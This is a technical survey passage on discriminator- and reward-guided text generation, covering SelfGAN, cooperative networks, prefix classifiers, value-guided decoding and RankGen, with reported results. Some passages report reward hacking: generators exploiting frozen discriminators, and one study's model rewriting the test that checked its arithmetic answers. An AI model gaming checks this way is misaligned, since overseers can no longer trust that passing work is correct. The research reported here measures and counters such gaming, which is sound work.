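SelfGAN turns the results of the search into training data. For each training article, the search produces a summary using the current generator and discriminator. The generator then trains on that summary with the ordinary next-token loss, as if a human had written it. The discriminator learns to distinguish it from the human-written summary, and the process repeats with the updated models. The discriminator never supplies a reward, so the generator avoids the sparse, noisy signal that limited earlier text GANs.

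The trained generator no longer needed the expensive search to do well. With ordinary beam search, the held-out discriminator classified 12.7% of its summaries as human, compared with 11.8% for tree search with the original generator. Using tree search as well raised this to 15.3%, and ROUGE-1 reached 39.0. (The paper's text describes the rise as 8.6% to 15.3%, but 8.6% is the guiding discriminator's figure; the held-out one started at 8.4%.)

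SelfGAN kept about 47% of its gain with tree search when scored by the held-out discriminator, compared with 30% for the original generator. This may be partly because SelfGAN's later searches followed updated versions of its discriminator, so they had less opportunity to exploit the first version's particular errors.

SelfGAN also recovered the lost accuracy. With tree search, its consistency rating was 3.9, the same as for the original generator with beam search, while coherence rose to 3.9 and relevance to 4.2. The experiment does not show why, because both the generator and the discriminator had changed. Perhaps the generator learned patterns common to many search outputs but not the mistakes that occurred only once. The retrained discriminator may also have scored inaccurate summaries lower.

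The discriminator was essential. As a control, the researchers trained the generator on its own beam-search outputs without a discriminator. Over time, the direction of its training updates moved away from the direction human summaries would have given, whereas in SelfGAN the two directions grew closer.

Training SelfGAN on the news articles took 26 hours on four graphics cards, compared with two hours for ordinary training. For questions, it took six hours instead of half an hour. The researchers call this extra computation their main limitation. However, training happens only once, while tree search needs up to 50 runs of each model for every token it generates, or about 3,000 of each for a 61-token summary.

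### When plain reranking is enough

A simpler search can find texts that score as well as those from tree search if the candidates differ enough. *PPL-MCTS* (Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak, 2022) compared the two approaches on a related problem, writing reviews with a given opinion or tweets with a given emotion. Its discriminator estimated whether a text had the requested tone, not whether a human had written it.

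They also made their judge more independent than the one in *To Beam Or Not To Beam*. They split each dataset in two, trained the generator and the guiding discriminator on one part, and trained a separate classifier and language model on the other. In the table, accuracy is the share of texts that the separate classifier assigned to the requested class. Perplexity is computed with the separate language model, and very high values suggest garbled text.

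| Method | English reviews: accuracy, perplexity | Tweets: accuracy, perplexity | French reviews: accuracy, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking beam-search outputs | 88%, 3.1 | 72%, 3.7 | 64%, 3.3 |
| Reranking 10 beam-sampling outputs | 97%, 3.8 | 67%, 3.9 | 88%, 3.9 |
| Reranking 50 random samples | 99%, 16.5 | 87%, 11.7 | 92%, 14.3 |
| Tree search | 97%, 5.7 | 84%, 4.8 | 89%, 5.0 |

Beam search produced candidates that were too similar, so the discriminator had little to choose from. With 50 random samples, reranking was slightly more accurate than tree search on all three datasets. It also takes less computation. For a 98-token review, both methods run the generator about 4,900 times, but reranking needs only 50 discriminator scores, while tree search needs up to 4,900.

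However, three French speakers who rated 50 French reviews from each method on a scale from 1 to 5 gave the reranked samples 2.83 for readability and tree search 4.05. They also rated the reranked texts lower for tone, at 4.00 against 4.43, perhaps because it is hard to tell whether a garbled review is positive. Reranking selected the final sample by the discriminator's score alone, and the discriminator had not learned to penalise bad writing. In tree search, the PUCT formula favours tokens to which the generator assigns high probability throughout the search. The published results also use the settings that gave the highest accuracy, which may have favoured very random sampling.

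Beam sampling, which adds randomness to beam search, gave a better compromise between accuracy and perplexity for reviews. With only ten candidates, it matched or nearly matched the accuracy of tree search and had lower perplexity. It did much worse on tweets, and readers did not evaluate its texts.

Coop-MCTS scores unfinished text, but Chaffin and colleagues also tried extending each prefix with a few randomly drawn tokens before scoring it. Adding ten tokens raised accuracy on the French reviews from 89% to 95% and hardly changed perplexity. The longer text probably made the discriminator's scores more reliable, but each score required more runs of the generator.

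A lack of variety also limits reranking with newer models. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained discriminators to distinguish answers by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 from those by a smaller model. Given one answer from each model, the discriminators scored the GPT-5.1 answer higher 83% of the time for answers written for adults and 91% for those written for children. But when they scored 16 answers from the smaller model, the top-scoring answer beat a randomly picked alternative in only 58% of comparisons, excluding ties. The 16 answers were often similar, and distinguishing two models' answers is a different task from ranking one model's answers.

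### Generative Cooperative Networks

SelfGAN trains its generator on texts that the discriminator scores highly, which can become a problem as the generator improves. Lamprier and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the generator already writes exactly as humans do. The best possible discriminator then gives every text, including nonsense, a score of 0.5. If the training target depends on this score alone, it favors all texts equally, and the generator unlearns everything. SelfGAN is less vulnerable because its search considers only tokens to which the generator assigns reasonably high probability.

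Their solution, Generative Cooperative Networks, multiplies the score by the previous generator's probability. The new target is

q(y) = P_old(y) × D(y) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If D is 0.5 for every text, it cancels out, and a perfect generator stays as it is.

Suppose only two texts are possible, and humans write the first 80% of the time. A generator that starts by writing it 50% of the time moves to 68% after one round with an ideal discriminator, then to 75% and 78% after the next two. Multiplying by the odds D/(1 − D), as in residual energy-based models, would reach 80% in one round, but only if the discriminator were ideal. Multiplying by D takes more rounds, but it limits the damage from a discriminator that greatly overrates a text, because D cannot exceed one.

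The researchers proved that the generator converges to the human distribution if both models have enough capacity, each reaches its optimum in every round, and the initial generator gives nonzero probability to every text that humans write. For an imperfect discriminator, they proved that moving the generator to the target reduces its Kullback–Leibler divergence from human writing by at least log(η/(1 − η)), if the geometric mean of the probabilities the discriminator gives to the correct label is at least η on both human and machine texts, and η is above one half. With η = 0.6, the reduction is at least about 0.41.

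Nobody can sample directly from the target, so the team drew training texts by other methods and gave each a weight to correct for the difference. These are the results in summarisation, with ordinary beam search at test time:

| Training method | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.8 |
| SelfGAN with tree search | 38.6 |
| Cooperative network, random samples | 36.8 |
| Cooperative network, mostly nucleus samples | 39.0 |
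| Cooperative network, mostly tree search | 39.1 |

Tree search added only 0.1 points over nucleus sampling but took 32 hours of training instead of eight. The nucleus setting was so narrow that sampling was close to greedy decoding, almost always selecting the most probable token. On question generation, the two methods were also within 0.6 points of each other on every overlap measure. Most of the improvement therefore did not require tree search. A version with a three-billion-parameter generator reached 44.2, but the team did not report results for the same generator with ordinary training, so it is unclear how much the method contributed. All these comparisons use word overlap, which is a poor measure of the factual errors that readers found in the earlier study.

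### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

With a fixed generator, DAS needed only one round of discriminator retraining. If the generator is also being trained, its outputs keep changing, and a frozen discriminator soon scores text unlike its training data. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the generator began to exploit a frozen discriminator after about 300 training steps, but remained stable for thousands of steps when the two were trained together.

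The generator and discriminator had to start at similar levels. Before training them jointly, the researchers warmed up both models on answers from GPT-5-Chat, the stronger model that the generator was learning to imitate. When they skipped the discriminator's warm-up, GPT-4o's score for the resulting 7-billion-parameter model fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from training only on GPT-5-Chat's answers. With a 3-billion-parameter generator, increasing the discriminator from 3 to 7 billion parameters also lowered the score, from 48.9 to 47.8.

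Co-training did not fully stop answers from getting longer. The 14-billion-parameter model's answers to the main test prompts grew from 322 to 439 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged 329. The researchers also chose which version of each model to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so some of the stability in the final results may come from that selection.

Wiliński and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison. Their discriminator was a simple classifier that used eight measurements of an answer, including its helpfulness, topic and length. Starting from the same trained generator, they either froze this classifier or kept refitting it to recent answers. With the frozen classifier, average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, the classifier scored the generator's answer above GPT-5.1's in about 92% of random pairs. But an AI judge preferred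 the generator's answers to the original model's in only 58.1% of decided comparisons, down from 79.0% before this stage of training. With refitting, average length stayed near 648 tokens, and the judge preferred the generator's answers in 85.8% of decided comparisons.

Almost all of this difference came from length. With length removed from the eight measurements, the frozen classifier reached 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%. If developers know which feature the generator can easily exploit, removing it may therefore work about as well as continual retraining.

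Retraining can also catch a form of cheating after it appears. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles where it could earn the reward by rewriting the test that checked its answer. Training on the test result alone led to cheating in more than 96% of answers. The team then multiplied this reward by the score of a co-trained discriminator, which compared the model's answers with mostly honest examples. Cheating began to spread around step 30 but soon fell back, and the final rate was 1%. The researchers think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the model had written the answer.

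The same method was less stable for stories. A discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short as each model adjusted to the other. Training became steadier when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. Damani and colleagues evaluated the stories with a different, stronger AI judge to avoid rewarding the quirks of the one used in training. The stronger judge chose the model's stories over human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%.

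Even independent judges can disagree about the size of an improvement. Ma and colleagues mixed older examples into their discriminator's training, then evaluated their method with three AI judges that had played no part in that training. All three rated the method above ordinary co-training, but one judge's scores showed a total improvement of 1.7 points over one original model, while another's showed 4.6.

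Retraining may not be enough when the reward comes from people's preferences. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Guerreiro, 2026) reports that, in counselling and creative writing, a reward model's score kept rising while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell, which is over-optimisation in the full sense. Guerreiro had a language model regularly review the outputs and write penalties for recurring faults that the reward model seemed to favour. These penalties still helped after the reward model had been retrained on the faults they targeted.

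Co-training may also be unnecessary for some purposes. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected a small model's answers once, before training, and paired them with GPT-5-Chat's answers to the same prompts. It then used direct preference optimisation to make GPT-5-Chat's answers more probable and the model's own less probable. This matched or beat the co-trained discriminator from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times as fast. The main training stage has no separate discriminator and generates no new answers, so the model cannot search for text that a scorer overrates.

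## Classifiers that score unfinished text

Stepwise reranking and tree search may need thousands of discriminator scores for a single summary, mostly for unfinished text. The classifier's design determines how many continuations a search can consider in practice, and the meaning of a score for a partial sentence depends on its training labels.

### Three designs

In *Which Discriminator for Cooperative Text Generation?*, Chaffin, Scialom and colleagues (2022) compared three classifier designs as guides for the same tree search. They built all three from BERT so that any difference in results would come from the design. The classifiers recognised the sentiment of Amazon reviews or the topic of news articles, rather than telling human text from machine text.

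In a bidirectional classifier, the internal representation of each token depends on the tokens before and after it. This usually gives the best accuracy. However, a new token changes the representations of all the earlier ones, so the classifier has to process the whole prefix again at every step.

In a left-to-right classifier, each token's representation depends only on the text up to that point, so the classifier can store earlier computations and reuse them. When a prefix reaches 60 tokens, each attention layer (which relates tokens to one another) computes about 60 new scores, compared with 3,600 in a bidirectional classifier.

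The generative design comes from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*. Its classifier is itself a language model, which predicts the next token for a given class of text. It runs once for each class, and Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a classification. If both classes are equally common,

P(positive | text) = P(text | positive) / (P(text | positive) + P(text | negative))

Suppose the words "The film was" are equally likely in both classes, and the next word is "superb" with probability 0.06 in positive reviews and 0.02 in negative ones. Adding "superb" then makes the text 75% likely to be positive. The same two runs, one for each class, give this probability for every word in the vocabulary. Words that are equally common in both classes don't change it, so a classifier trained on film reviews can guide other kinds of writing without filling it with film vocabulary.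 A discriminator of this design that distinguishes human text from machine text would need one model of each.

### Calls per step and the need for a shortlist

If a beam search keeps five prefixes and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each step has 250,000 possible extensions. A shortlist might reduce these to the ten that the generator ranks highest, as in Discriminative Adversarial Search (DAS).

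| Design | Calls for all extensions | Tokens processed | Calls for a shortlist of ten | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | 250,000 | 15,250,000 | 10 | 610 |
| Left-to-right | 250,000 | 250,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Generative, two classes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If each call takes a millisecond, scoring every extension with either of the first two designs would take more than four minutes per token. The generative classifier needs only one call per prefix and class, which comes to ten calls. The other designs also need ten if the search shortlists ten tokens for the whole beam, but they need 50 if it shortlists ten for each prefix.

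Krause and colleagues measured the time saved using the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. The model alone took 0.060 seconds per token, and adding a generative classifier a quarter of its size raised this to 0.095 seconds. PPLM, an earlier method that repeatedly adjusts the generator's internal state using a classifier's gradients, took 3.116 seconds per token.

A shortlist excludes any word that the generator ranks too low, however highly the classifier would score it. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) varied the shortlist's length while steering GPT-2 towards topics such as space or politics. With 100 candidates per step, the average passage contained 0.54 words from a hidden list of topic words, compared with 0.59 for 200 candidates and 0.61 for 400. The gain from 200 to 400 was small, so long shortlists lost little by excluding words in this case.

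The loss is greater when the goal conflicts with what the generator tends to write. *BEAMR* (Landsman, Chen and Zaidi, 2022) uses beam search to generate a few short continuations and a classifier's scores to help choose which one to add. When the task was to continue positive openings negatively, 73% of BEAMR's results stayed positive, compared with 40% for GeDi, which can raise the probability of any word. Replacing the generator with one tuned on negative text reduced BEAMR's figure to 28%, so the original generator had probably produced too few negative candidates. But human raters found BEAMR's negative text more fluent than GeDi's. A shortlist also excludes many low-ranked words that are bad choices.

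### Accuracy, output quality and running time

Chaffin and colleagues tested three classifiers on existing reviews and articles. All three started at chance accuracy and improved with each token until they plateaued. The bidirectional classifier was the most accurate and the generative one the least, but the differences were small and appeared only near the plateau. The bidirectional classifier therefore had no visible advantage at the start of a text, where a wrong choice affects everything that follows.

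The researchers then used each classifier to guide 500 texts. A separate BERT classifier, trained on different data, checked whether each text had the requested sentiment or topic:

| Guide | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: perplexity | News: accuracy | News: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 10.49 | 86.6% | 29.08 |
| Bidirectional | 96.0% | 12.25 | 94.8% | 29.13 |
| Left-to-right | 93.0% | 11.98 | 93.4% | 29.99 |
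| Left-to-right, twice the search | 93.6% | 10.73 | 94.6% | 30.92 |
| Generative | 84.4% | 11.92 | 91.8% | 29.43 |

The bidirectional guide's lead over the left-to-right one was not statistically significant. The judge was also a bidirectional BERT, so it may have shared some of that guide's errors. The choice of classifier had no significant effect on perplexity or on the variety of the texts.

The generative classifier did much worse on reviews than its accuracy on existing text would suggest. Chaffin and colleagues think its signal was too weak, because it gave the correct class a lower probability on average. Length normalisation may have contributed, because GeDi divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens, so by the 60th token each token accounts for only a sixtieth of the average. The generative classifier handled random text better than the other two, giving it scores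 close to 0.5 while they strongly favoured one class.

The bidirectional classifier's extra running time grew in proportion to the length of the text. Decoding with the left-to-right classifier could run more than twice as many simulations and still finish sooner, and the extra simulations nearly closed the accuracy gap on news.

On reviews, the generative classifier needed an average of 1,685 more calls than the other designs. Tree search often tries a single continuation and then goes deeper, which takes one call with an ordinary classifier and two with a generative one. Making the search explore more widely cut accuracy by ten points, and the generative design still needed over 600 extra calls. Chaffin and colleagues recommend left-to-right classifiers for tree search and expect the generative design to suit methods that compare many next words, such as beam search.

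### Who wrote a prefix and how the text will end

A score for a prefix can estimate either whether a human wrote it or whether the text will turn out well if the generator continues from there. These targets are easy to confuse because the training looks almost the same. In both cases, researchers copy a whole text's label onto every prefix.

DAS uses the first target. In its training data, humans also finished every opening they wrote, but during the search the generator has to finish the opening.

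The second target is an expected future score, usually called a value:

V(prefix) = sum over all endings of P_g(ending | prefix) × r(prefix + ending)

r is the score of the finished text. If r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, V is the probability of success. To learn V, researchers let the generator write many texts, check each one, and label all its prefixes with the result. The logistic loss is smallest when the classifier's output for a prefix equals the fraction of successful texts among those that start with that prefix. This fraction is an estimate of V.

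Suppose a summary of an article about interest rates could start with "Despite" or "Rates":

| First word | Human probability | Generator probability | Probability that a human wrote it | Probability that the generator finishes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Despite | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Rates | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.7 |

Professional writers easily handle the long clause after "Despite", but this generator usually fails to complete it coherently. A search picks "Despite" if it uses the first target and "Rates" if it uses V. The dead ends in DAS could arise when the search picks an opening that is typical of good writers but that the generator cannot continue.

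### Expected future scores in FUDGE and NADO

Yang and Klein used Bayes' rule to show how such a classifier should steer. If a means that the finished text has the desired property, then

P(next word | prefix, a) ∝ P(next word | prefix) × P(a | prefix + next word)

They tested this on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's sonnets. Given the first line, GPT-2 had to write a second with ten syllables, the right rhythm, a rhyme and the end of a sentence. In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, the system could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth. FUDGE satisfied all the rules 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned generator and never for GPT-2 alone. (Shakespeare's own lines scored 45%, because the automatic checker rejected loose rhymes and unfamiliar words.)

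Meng, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, or NADO, derived the exact probabilities for a generator that must always succeed while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour:

P*(next word | prefix) = P_g(next word | prefix) × V(prefix + next word) / V(prefix)

If V(prefix) is 0.4, a word that would raise V to 0.6 becomes 1.5 times as probable, and a word that would lower it to 0.2 becomes half as probable. The new probabilities add up to one because V(prefix) is the average of V over all next words, weighted by the generator's probabilities.

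A learned V may break this averaging rule, so Meng and colleagues penalised violations during training. They proved that if every estimate is within a factor δ of the truth, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal and actual distributions is less than (2L + 2) ln δ for a text of L tokens. If the estimates also obey the averaging rule, the bound falls to 2 ln δ. For δ = 1.1 (errors of up to 10%) and L = 60, the bounds are 11.6 and 0.19. Their network also outputs a value for every possible next word in one call, so it needs no shortlist or separate model for each class.

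In a test of translating informal Spanish into formal English, BLEU was 16.98 without guidance, 17.96 with FUDGE and 20.84 with NADO, which also produced slightly more formal text. Meng and colleagues attribute the gain to the training data. FUDGE's classifier had learned from unrelated English sentences, so its scores did not reflect how this generator would finish a translation, whereas NADO had learned from the generator's own translations. But NADO's network also had access to the Spanish source, which FUDGE's classifier did not, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

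### Reward models on partial answers

A similar problem arose later with reward models. ARGS, a 2024 method, scores every prefix with a reward model trained only on finished answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) that such training does not constrain the scores of prefixes. A reward model could give every unfinished answer a score of zero and still fit its training data perfectly, which would leave the search without guidance until the last token.

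ARGS can do worse than no guidance. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a small Qwen model and scored the finished answers with an independent reward model. On general instructions, ARGS lowered the average score from 1.81 without guidance to −9.57. On harmful requests, it raised the average from −6.47 to −3.51, but guidance from a model trained to score prefixes raised it to 16.25.

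Rashid and colleagues trained their reward model on prefixes by giving each pair of prefixes the human preference between the two full answers. The difference between two prefix scores then estimates the chance that one leads to the preferred answer, but the estimate reflects the endings in the preference data, not those the generator would write. In English–German translation, BLEU was 31.7 with greedy decoding, 29.4 with ARGS and 33.2 with the new scores, but the margins of error were about 3.5 points. Scoring ten candidates per token added 4.3 times the generator's computation when the reward model was a little under half the generator's size, and 0.47 times when it was about a twentieth of the size.

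Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, avoided the separate calls by giving the reward model the form of a language model. The reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities that this second model gives to its tokens:

r(x, y) = log P_r(y₁ | x) + log P_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Training raises the sum for the preferred answer in each pair. A single run of the trained model then gives a reward for every possible next token. The system samples from the generator's probabilities multiplied by a power of P_r. Writing 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds, compared with 131 seconds for Transfer-Q, which extends ten candidates by 20 tokens each before scoring them.

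GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answers to ARGS's in 65% of comparisons and preferred ARGS's in 26%. GenARM roughly tied with a generator tuned by direct preference optimisation, at 48% to 45%. The researchers also reported that ARGS often produced gibberish as its answers grew longer. In another test, guiding a 70-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter reward model achieved over 70% of the improvement that tuning the generator would have brought. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) extend the design to several objectives at once.

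Xu and colleagues proved that this form can represent any reward for whole answers, apart from a constant for each prompt. Sampling token by token is still inexact, because the correct probability of a token depends on the endings that the generator would write after it, and multiplying the two models' next-token probabilities does not account for those endings.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring a prefix by the reward of its best possible ending rather than by its expected reward. If one ending in a thousand has a reward of 10 and the rest have a reward of 0, the best-ending score is 10 and the expected score is 0.01. The best-ending score is useful only if the search can find that ending.

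### Learning and using value functions

Even with the right target, a value function can be hard to learn. The usual method trains the value of every prefix to match the reward of the whole answer. With unlimited data this would give the expected reward, but beyond the first few tokens almost every prefix in a dataset occurs only once, with one outcome. Hu and colleagues found that the predicted values became nearly uniform after the early tokens, so they helped little in choosing the next token.

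Their alternative requires only that the values of an answer's prefixes average to the answer's reward. On general instructions, this raised the average score from 3.13 with the usual method to 5.53. But the new values are no longer expected rewards, since a reward of 6 fits the values 2, 6 and 10 as well as it fits 6, 6 and 6. Steering only the 20% to 80% of tokens where the generator was most uncertain gave the best balance between reward and computation.

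*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that steering with a learned value function made the results worse, even though the function was trained on 100,000 answers by Llama3-8B-Instruct, scored by a strong reward model. With a second reward model, steering made almost no difference. The same architecture had worked on answers from a Qwen model.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of bad estimates by using the value V only as a filter. V is the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The system draws several candidates for the next token from the generator and keeps the first whose value is at least a threshold c. If none qualifies, it keeps the one with the highest value. The filter doesn't change the relative probabilities of the tokens that pass, so small errors in estimating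 V matter only for tokens whose value is near c.

This also limits how often the filter interrupts safe answers. With exact values, the share interrupted is at most c/(1 − c) times the average of (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of a safe answer to a given prompt. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, the limit is 1.2% for c = 0.1 and 11% for c = 0.5. The proof depends on the averaging rule from NADO, which learned values may break, so the researchers instead set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers.

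They then added random noise to the values, up to twice the values' normal variation. On one dataset, 93.5% of answers were harmless without noise and 87.5% with the most noise, compared with 76% for the unguided generator. On another, the figures were 93.5% without noise and 94.5% with the most, which suggests that precise values contributed little to the gain there. The filter did better than exponential reweighting by value in 14 of 15 comparisons, though many differences were within the margin of error. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied both the safety labels for training and the final safety ratings, so the filter may have learned that model's mistakes.

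## Long-form writing and the difference between human-like and good

A scorer can learn to judge whether a passage is human-written, whether it fits its context or whether it is good, depending on its training examples. These are separate targets, because a human-written passage may belong to a different chapter, and one that follows perfectly from its opening may still be dull. The differences matter most in long, open-ended writing, where there is no single correct answer.

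### A committee of four discriminators

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, built four small discriminators to guide a recurrent network, which was then the usual kind of generator. Its longer texts were repetitive, generic and sometimes self-contradictory. The team took its four targets from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims tell speakers to give the right amount of information, to be truthful, to be relevant and to be clear. Each discriminator learned from different examples:

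| Discriminator | Good example | Bad example | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Human continuation | Generator's continuation | How similar each word is to the words just before it |
| Entailment | Two compatible sentences that say different things | Two sentences that contradict or imply each other | Pairs of complete sentences |
| Relevance | The true continuation | A human-written ending from elsewhere in the corpus | Opening and continuation |
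| Style | Human continuation | Generator's continuation | The words used, ignoring their order |

The repetition discriminator takes as input only a list of numbers, one for each word in the text. Each number is the word's highest similarity to any of the few words before it, with 1 meaning an exact repeat. The discriminator can therefore learn how much repetition is natural, unlike a rule that bans every repeated phrase.

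The entailment discriminator was trained on two existing collections with more than 940,000 labelled sentence pairs. It compares each new sentence with every earlier one and keeps the worst score, which penalises both contradictions and sentences that merely restate an earlier one. The score changes only when a sentence is complete, because the last few words can reverse its meaning.

The other three discriminators were trained on prefixes of equal length, so they could not use length as a clue. The discriminator in Discriminative Adversarial Search (DAS) may have done so.

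A weighted sum combines the discriminators with the generator:

score(x, y) = log P_g(y | x) + λ₁s₁(x, y) + λ₂s₂(x, y) + λ₃s₃(x, y) + λ₄s₄(x, y)

Each s is the logarithm of a discriminator's probability, and each λ is its weight. With one discriminator, this is the formula that DAS used two years later. The search keeps ten prefixes and extends each with its ten most probable next words. It then draws ten of the 100 candidates at random, favouring those with high scores, because always taking the top ten left the beam with too little variety.

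### Learning the weights

The DAS team picked its weight by trial, but Holtzman and colleagues learned theirs. For each training passage, the system writes a continuation y′ with the current weights and compares its score with that of the human continuation y:

loss = (score(x, y) − score(x, y′))²

Suppose the human text has a log-probability of −62 under the generator and the system's own text has −51. This example uses only the repetition discriminator, which scores them −0.1 and −2.3. With a discriminator weight of λ = 1, the totals are −62.1 and −53.3, so the system still scores its own text higher. With λ = 5, both totals are −62.5 and the loss is zero. A larger weight would put the human text ahead but would also raise the loss, so training moves the totals toward a tie. The system then writes new text with the new weights, and the comparison repeats.

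### Crowd workers' judgments

The team tested the committee on novels by unpublished authors and on hotel reviews. Each system read five sentences and wrote five more. Three crowd workers compared the two continuations in each of 100 pairs:

| Comparison | Novels: better, equal, worse | Hotel reviews: better, equal, worse |
|---|---|---|
| Committee against generator alone | 47%, 20%, 32% | 47%, 19%, 34% |
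| Committee against human text | 53%, 18%, 29% | 25%, 18%, 57% |
| Generator alone against human text | 41%, 7%, 52% | 38%, 10%, 52% |

The committee beat the unaided generator on both kinds of text. Some of that gain may come from the search method, because the unaided generator used ordinary beam search with a beam size of five and no random sampling.

Crowd workers also preferred the committee's text to the actual novels. Holtzman and colleagues explain that the real continuations were more surprising and often referred to earlier parts of the book, while the machine's just carried on from the last few sentences. They also found it hard to get workers to spend much time on each example. A hurried reader may prefer the more predictable text, so this preference does not show that the machine wrote better.

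For hotel reviews, the committee beat the generator on its own, but it won less often against human reviews, 25% of the time compared with the generator's 38%. Comparisons between pairs of systems therefore do not always produce a consistent ranking.

The researchers tested each discriminator separately on hotel reviews. With only the repetition discriminator, the system beat the plain generator by 50% to 27%, a wider margin than with all four. None of the other three improved overall quality on its own. The repetition discriminator raised relevance ratings by 0.37 points on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.10 for the relevance discriminator. Most of the benefit of combining the discriminators thus seems to have come from reducing repetition, an obvious flaw in machine-written text.

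*Discourse Understanding and Factual Consistency in Abstractive Summarization* (Gabriel et al., 2019) adapted the idea to scientific abstracts. Its system, Co-opNet, generates 20 or 30 candidate abstracts from a paper's introduction and reranks them using discriminators. One discriminator learned to tell pairs of neighbouring sentences in a human-written abstract from pairs further apart in the same abstract. Because both kinds of pair are human-written, it has to learn how sentences follow one another. Another measures how many of the abstract's key phrases appear in the introduction.

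When Co-opNet used the discriminator for neighbouring sentences, crowd workers preferred its abstract to the plain generator's in 31% of judgments and the generator's in 25%, and the rest were ties. When they compared Co-opNet's abstracts with human-written ones, they chose the human-written abstract about two thirds of the time for both coherence and factual accuracy.

### Scoring a continuation against its opening

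*RankGen* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022) mainly targets how well a continuation fits the opening, and it uses a much larger scorer, with 1.2 billion parameters. The scorer converts the opening and each possible continuation into vectors (lists of numbers). Each continuation's score is the dot product of its vector and the opening's, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results.

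During training, the true continuation c competes with a set of wrong ones for the opening p:

loss = −log [exp(p · c) / sum of exp(p · candidate) over all candidates]

Suppose the true continuation scores 4, a passage from elsewhere in the book scores 2, and a machine-written continuation scores 3. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 20.1, so the true continuation's share of their sum is 0.67. The loss is 0.41, and training reduces it by raising that share.

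Each training batch contains 1,536 openings from one document, each with its true continuation and one machine-written continuation. For each opening, the discriminator is trained to identify the true continuation among 3,072 candidates. The wrong answers are the true continuations of the other 1,535 openings and all 1,536 machine-written ones.

The choice of wrong answers determines what the score means. If N(y) is the probability of text y among the wrong answers for an opening x, an ideal scorer learns

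log P_h(y | x) − log N(y)

plus a constant for each opening, which does not affect the ranking. When the wrong answers are machine continuations of the same opening, N is the generator's probability, and the score is the human-to-machine ratio used in resampling by energy. When they are passages from the same book, N is how common the passage is in the book as a whole. The score then measures how much more likely the passage is after this particular opening, which is a measure of fit.

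### Why RankGen needs both kinds of wrong answer

Passages from the same book are fluent and often mention the same characters, so a scorer cannot reject them for bad grammar or a different subject and has to check whether the events and sentences connect. However, these passages contain no machine errors, so training on them cannot teach a scorer to detect a generator's loops or invented details. Machine continuations contain such errors, but they usually stay close to the opening's subject, so a scorer can reject them without learning much about continuity.

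Krishna and colleagues tested this by training separate versions. The table shows how often each one chose the true continuation of an opening from a book over a single wrong one:

| Scorer | Against a passage from the same book | Against a machine continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the largest GPT-2 | 72.9% | 21.5% |
| RankGen trained on machine continuations only | 80.2% | 94.7% |
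| RankGen trained on same-book passages only | 99.1% | 69.8% |
| RankGen trained on both | 99.1% | 92.0% |

Humans chose correctly 94.5% of the time in the same-book test. GPT-2 scored 21.5%, far below chance, because language models usually give machine text a higher probability than human text.

Combining the two kinds of wrong answer worked well on books, but on Wikipedia accuracy against machine continuations fell from 89.2% to 74.9%. This may be because only one of the 3,071 wrong answers in each competition is a machine continuation of the same opening, so that comparison has little influence on training.

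### RankGen as a reranker and inside beam search

The researchers tested RankGen with four generators, from 345 million to 11 billion parameters, on openings from books and Wikipedia. Each opening had 256 tokens and each continuation 128. MAUVE, the measure of similarity between sets of human and machine text, gave these averages:

| Method | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| One nucleus sample | 77.3 |
| Best of 20 by the language model's perplexity | 65.2 |
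| Best of 20 by words shared with the opening | 79.7 |
| Best of 20 by RankGen, trained on machine continuations only | 80.2 |
| Best of 20 by RankGen, trained on same-book passages only | 81.4 |
| Best of 20 by RankGen, trained on both | 82.6 |
| Best of 20 by RankGen, trained on both and on four kinds of text | 83.4 |
| The same RankGen inside beam search | 85.0 |

Choosing the most predictable of several samples made the text less human-like than taking a single sample, for the same reason that beam search often produces repetitive prose. Choosing by the number of words a continuation shares with its opening, a very crude measure of relevance, worked surprisingly well. It came within 0.5 points of a billion-parameter version of RankGen trained only to tell human from machine text.

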